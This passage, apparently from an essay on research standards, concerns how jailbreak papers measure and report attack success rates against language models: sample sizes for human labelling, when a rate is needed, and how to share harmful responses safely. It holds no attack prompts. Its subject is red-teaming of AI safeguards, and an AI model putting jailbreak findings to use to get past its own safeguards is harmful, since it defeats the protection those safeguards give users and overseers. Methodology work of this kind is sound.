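The rule could allow small samples when the claim is modest. With 50 labels instead of 100, a precision of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 14 points. The corrected ASR in the invented study would lie between roughly 37% and 59%, still far below 80%. Claiming a 5-point lead over an earlier attack would require many more labels and far more than 50 prompts. Teams that can't obtain any labels could publish the narrower claim about refusals.

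Some papers don't need an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers often attack a system to show that a weakness exists, and a single clear example is enough for that. A mandatory standard should therefore apply only when authors report a rate or use one to compare attacks, models or defences. Some authors might drop the rate to avoid the work of meeting the standard, but readers would lose little if the rate was unreliable and the example was convincing.

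The objection about harmful content is more serious for some subjects than others. Publishing thousands of successful responses could give working instructions to people who couldn't have obtained them otherwise. The NeurIPS code of ethics already says that authors should follow a system owner's disclosure procedures when they expose a security flaw, and that models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards such as controlled access. Saved responses could be protected the same way.

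Most checks don't require releasing the responses publicly. NeurIPS reviewers have to keep submitted code and data confidential, so authors could let them read the responses without publishing any. Other readers could recalculate precision, the ASR and the overlap between settings from a table with a prompt number, a verdict and a human label for each response. Gao was more cautious and released only summary results from his human check, so outsiders can't re-examine the 80 judgements. Even with the table, readers couldn't tell whether the labellers were right. Somebody outside the team would have to read the responses, and a conference could appoint a few people to do so for the papers with the most dangerous material.
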